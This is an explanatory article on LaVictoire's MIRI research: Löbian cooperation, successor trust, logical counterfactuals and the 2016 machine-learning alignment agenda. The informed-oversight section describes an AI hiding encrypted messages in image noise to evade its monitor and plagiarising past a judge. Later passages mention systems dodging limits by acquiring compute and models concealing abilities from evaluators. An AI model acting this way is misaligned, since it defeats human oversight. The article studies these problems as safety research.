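With three or more players, the number of simulations can grow uncontrollably, because each run starts several others. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this in a 2025 AAAI conference paper. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can stop simulating at the same depth. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can support the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's text-matching programs, without depending on identical code. Without shared randomness, their programs still support many more outcomes than Oesterheld's original, but no simulation-based program can support the full range.

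### Language models as players

In several recent experiments with open code, a language model reads the opponent's program or strategy and judges what it will do, instead of proving it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

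They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each pair of agents played ten games, and each agent could read the other's previous program before writing its next one. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first game. Later ones mostly used simple rules like tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the one-shot problem, because ordinary repetition can explain much of the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also note that they did no formal verification.

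In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini reads one player's code, writes a program to play with it, and revises that program using error messages and scores. It does this for each player in turn. The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games with three actions per player. Both players receive the same payoff in these games, so neither is tempted to defect. The method was unstable in a grid game where two agents must collect food together, with average scores falling in the later steps. The finished programs do not read the other player's code, because the model already read it while writing them.

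*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to FairBot, although its strategies are short texts in ordinary language instead of code. One player sees the other's text and decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, and every pair plays in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the deciding player would do. Two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

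Mirror, which shares exactly when the other player would share with it, won among nine strategies with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. A strategy that, like PrudentBot, takes from players who share with everyone finished close behind Mirror. It gained by taking from four strategies that shared with it, but Chivalry did not share with it, because Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. The level-1 tit-for-tat program follows the same rule as Chivalry, so at least one designer thought such an opponent was worth entering.

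When Mirror plays Mirror, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots cooperate, but in Glass's game the judging model simply picked sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to the strategy. A different judge could pick taking without misreading either text.

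## What did LaVictoire do as a MIRI research fellow, and afterwards?

In March 2015, the month he joined MIRI, LaVictoire published *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, notes that grew out of a workshop talk. He wrote them to explain why so many MIRI papers cite a theorem from 1955. His short answer, which MIRI's *New report* quotes, is that the theorem captures what happens when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". Readers need some experience with proofs and programming but no mathematical logic. The notes cover Löb's theorem and provability logic, then apply them to modal combat and to a harder problem about machines that build other machines.

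### Trusting a successor

LaVictoire's example is a machine called Deep Thought 1, which takes an action only if it can prove that the action has good consequences. One possible action is to build Deep Thought 2, which has the same goals but can prove more. Deep Thought 1 cannot work out everything its successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be good. The argument is that Deep Thought 2 will act only when it has proved an action good, and that whatever it proves is true.

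The trouble is the claim that whatever Deep Thought 2 proves is true. Suppose Deep Thought 1 reasons in PA and its successor in a stronger system that includes PA. Write □₂P for "the successor's system proves P", where P says that some action is good. If PA could prove the successor reliable, it would prove each of these lines:

1. □P → □₂P, because the successor can prove everything that PA proves.
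2. □₂P → P, because the successor is reliable.
3. □P → P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. P, by Löb's theorem.

The argument works for any action, so Deep Thought 1 would "prove" that every action is good, including disastrous ones. It can therefore prove its successor reliable only if it is unreliable itself. It could trust a successor that used a suitably weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

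Line 3 also makes two FairBots cooperate, but in their case it follows from their code, because finding the proof makes them cooperate. Proving that an action is good doesn't make it good, so Deep Thought 1 has no such reason to accept line 3.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty. It is a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it proves that the change is useful. To replace its proof searcher with a slightly different one, the program must show that whatever the new searcher proves will be true.

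One reader suggested that Deep Thought 1 could assume its own reliability and derive its successor's from that. LaVictoire replied that, by Gödel's second theorem, a system that includes its own consistency among its axioms is inconsistent. Another reader took the suggestion to mean that the machine could keep its axioms and act if it proved "if I am consistent, this action is good". That reader acknowledged that this avoids the contradiction but still doesn't let a successor prove more than its maker.

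### Is logic the right setting?

Other readers asked why research on AI safety should begin with formal logic. One saw nothing in AI or cognitive science to suggest that agents work by deduction. Another pointed out that numerical methods often solve particular cases of problems that are intractable in general.

LaVictoire replied that fixed programs in formal systems are easier to prove theorems about, and compared this to searching under a streetlight before going into the dark. He expected many of the results to still hold when researchers added randomness and limits on computation. His example was Löbian cooperation between programs that search only for proofs up to a limited length, which Critch's bounded theorem covers.

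That answers the objection fairly well for cooperation, but less convincingly for the successor problem, where the doubt is whether a real machine would ever need the kind of proof that Löb's theorem blocks. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, had raised this doubt in an earlier exchange with a participant in MIRI's workshops. He said that human reasoning does not seem to run into the obstacle and that MIRI had offered no concrete system that does. He proposed that a machine accept only changes to its code that come with a proof of safety, and choose changes that are easy to check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, record which groups can lead to which, and check the resulting diagram.

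The participant replied that MIRI's work starts from this proposal. We expect such a machine to be safe because we believe that what it proves is true, but the machine cannot use the same reasoning about its successor. Checking the details may work for the next program, but it will not work for the millionth in a chain, which much smarter machines would have designed on principles unknown to us. The participant conceded that nobody could write down a real self-improving AI that ran into the obstacle, since nobody could write down such an AI at all.

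The disagreement depends on how advanced machines will improve themselves. If they need near-certainty about a very long series of changes, formal proof is a natural way to get it, so the obstacle matters. If they rely on testing and imperfect judgement, Löb's theorem does not apply in this form, but they still need some reason to trust a more capable successor.

### Logical counterfactuals

As a fellow, LaVictoire worked mainly on decision theory, corrigibility and logical counterfactuals, according to LaVictoire's Arbital profile. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a program returned something other than its actual output. Such claims are hard to interpret because a program's output is a mathematical fact, so any other output is impossible.

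The 2015 notes cover a failure called a spurious counterfactual. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It first searches for a PA-proof of this sentence, P:

*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.*

The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P, and the $10 otherwise. This looks harmless because P looks false. But if PA proves P, the program takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. This argument works inside PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the program takes the $5.

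One possible repair is to have a quantum random event occasionally determine the action, so that every option is sometimes actually taken. LaVictoire objected that this turns updateless decision theory into causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. A random event could make one of them defect while the other still cooperated, and defection would appear to have a payoff of 3. This result leaves out the reason to cooperate, which is that the two programs normally make the same choice.

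### The machine-learning agenda

During LaVictoire's first year, MIRI worked mainly on the theoretical agenda it had published in 2014, and ran a series of workshops in the summer of 2015. In May 2016, MIRI announced that LaVictoire, Critch and Jessica Taylor, half of its research team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new agenda, led by Taylor. The 2014 agenda made no assumption about what advanced AI would look like, but in the new one they would study what would happen if techniques similar to existing machine learning produced AI with general abilities comparable to a person's. Taylor expected this to make collaboration with machine-learning researchers easier than MIRI's recent work on game theory had.

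The full agenda followed in July. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: noticing when the training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and asking a person.
- Robust human imitation: copying what people do in complex and difficult tasks.
- Informed oversight: acting in ways that an overseer can assess accurately.
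- Generalizable environmental goals: putting a sandwich in a room, for example, instead of fooling the sensors that check for one.
- Conservative concepts: avoiding odd borderline cases, such as a minuscule screwdriver when someone asks for a screwdriver.
- Impact measures: limiting side effects without also preventing the intended benefits.
- Mild optimization: achieving a goal well enough without straining for the best possible result.
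- Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

The agenda does not use modal combat. It does not discuss Löb's theorem or programs that read each other's code, and it cites neither of LaVictoire's cooperation papers. Like the successor problem, it calls for solutions that keep working as systems become more capable. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as an assurance that a system would make no significant mistakes after some initial period.

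LaVictoire's contribution to the agenda is hard to separate from the others'. Taylor credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas, and LaVictoire and Critch, among others, with helping to develop them.

### Informed oversight

A developer can train a system by having people rate its actions, but this works only if the raters can tell good actions from bad ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels. It may be less intelligent than its human judge by many measures and still get away with plagiarism, because rewording an existing novel is easier than recognizing a reworded one.

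Their more extreme example shows that greater intelligence may not help the overseer at all. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B must check that A is not sending messages to system C. In a picture with no hidden message, the finest details of the colour values are random. A can encrypt a message with C's public key and hide it in those details. Without C's private key, B cannot distinguish the encrypted message from random noise.

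Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. The novelist's report might list the works the novel draws on. Training must reward an informative report even when it exposes plagiarism and lowers the novel's score, or the system will learn to leave things out. It is harder to decide what the report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a report designed to reveal both would still miss an offence nobody had thought of. Taylor and colleagues regarded methods for inspecting neural networks as a good first step, but thought existing work had not dealt with systems that could manipulate their overseers.

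Good behaviour in today's models does not settle this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A more optimistic view is that each well-behaved model can monitor a successor that is only slightly smarter. The cat pictures example suggests caution, because a small gap in intelligence doesn't help if the monitor lacks the information it needs.

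### Mild optimization

A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can get to make sure that it has made 1,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested having a system accept any plan that is good enough, but acknowledged that the first such plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan would meet a target of, for example, at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence.

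Taylor had proposed an alternative called the quantilizer in 2015. It starts from a probability distribution over actions that is reasonably safe to draw from, such as one based on what people normally do. It ranks the actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1%.

Restricting the choice to the top 1% makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as before, so expected harm can rise at most 100-fold, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If an ordinary action does 0.001 units of harm on average, the quantilizer does an average of at most 0.1. A system that always picks the highest-ranked action has no such limit, because it may choose something disastrous that the original distribution almost never produces.

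It is difficult to find a distribution of ordinary actions that is safe on average and whose best 1% usually solve the task. If only one action in a million would solve it, picking from the top 1% will nearly always fail, while picking from the top millionth could multiply expected harm by up to a million. The guarantee is therefore weakest on tasks that ordinary behaviour rarely accomplishes, which are often the ones people would most want an advanced system to do.

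Taylor and colleagues also proposed using video games with exploitable glitches to test which training methods produce high scores without using the glitches. They noted that a mild system might get around its limits by acquiring more computing power or passing the work to another machine, so mild optimization may depend on progress with instrumental incentives.

### What became of the agenda

In August 2016, MIRI said it expected modest progress on the new agenda from five researchers, including LaVictoire (MIRI, 2016). Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, scored progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). For 2016, he had predicted a 3 in both error tolerance and value specification, the two areas that covered most of the agenda. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the two areas scored 1 and 2, and Soares predicted a 1 for both in 2017.

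Research on trusting a smarter successor went better than expected, scoring 4 against a predicted 1. Most of that progress came from methods based on probability and fixed points, which MIRI had begun using in decision theory in place of provability. One such method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

The match between a copier and its opposite gives p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution if p must be true or false. If p is instead the probability of cooperation, the equation becomes p = 1 − p, and the solution is p = ½. Probabilities also suit agents that are uncertain about what they can prove.

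The machine-learning agenda did not recover. In a review of its 2017 work, MIRI (2018) still regarded the problems as highly important but had found the agenda "less obviously tractable" than its others. In 2017 it had raised its estimate of the chance that advanced AI would resemble existing systems, so the change was not due to MIRI thinking machine learning less important. MIRI wrote that it continued to revisit the problems regularly, but it had stopped publishing many of its results, so there is little public evidence of whether it made further progress on informed oversight or mild optimization.

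The same review says the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects "on good terms". It gives no names or dates, but LaVictoire probably left in 2017.

### Later work and views

LaVictoire returned to industry. His profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists jobs as a research scientist at Lyft and as a software engineering manager at Apple, working on products such as Siri. It lists his current job as a machine learning manager at the lending company Upstart, where his team generates loan terms for partner sites. The profile gives no dates for these jobs.

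LaVictoire has continued to write about AI risk under the username orthonormal. One post is about grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to handle new ones correctly. LaVictoire suggested that a powerful system with its own goals could also emerge suddenly inside a model.

Another post criticised Google DeepMind for testing its models' abilities only after it had trained the models on feedback. LaVictoire worried that this training teaches a model to stop displaying an ability without necessarily removing it. As with informed oversight, the evaluator sees the model's behaviour but needs to know what produced it.

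More recently, LaVictoire has proposed a minimum standard for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models without necessarily stopping it. A laboratory could not train a more capable generation until it had adequately resolved all significant alignment problems. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is instead a mandatory temporary pause in improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. A pause is simpler to enforce, since regulators could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models. LaVictoire's standard addresses the danger more directly, but someone would have to decide whether a laboratory had resolved the problems adequately.

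LaVictoire argues that public advocacy should talk about extinction directly. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected in *All of orthonormal's Comments + Replies*, LaVictoire said that polls showed many voters were open to the argument. LaVictoire also said that campaigning on the moderate harms of today's models could produce policies that prevent those harms but leave the larger risk untouched. Another commenter replied that the current harms and the larger risk are closely related, because both come from the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want.
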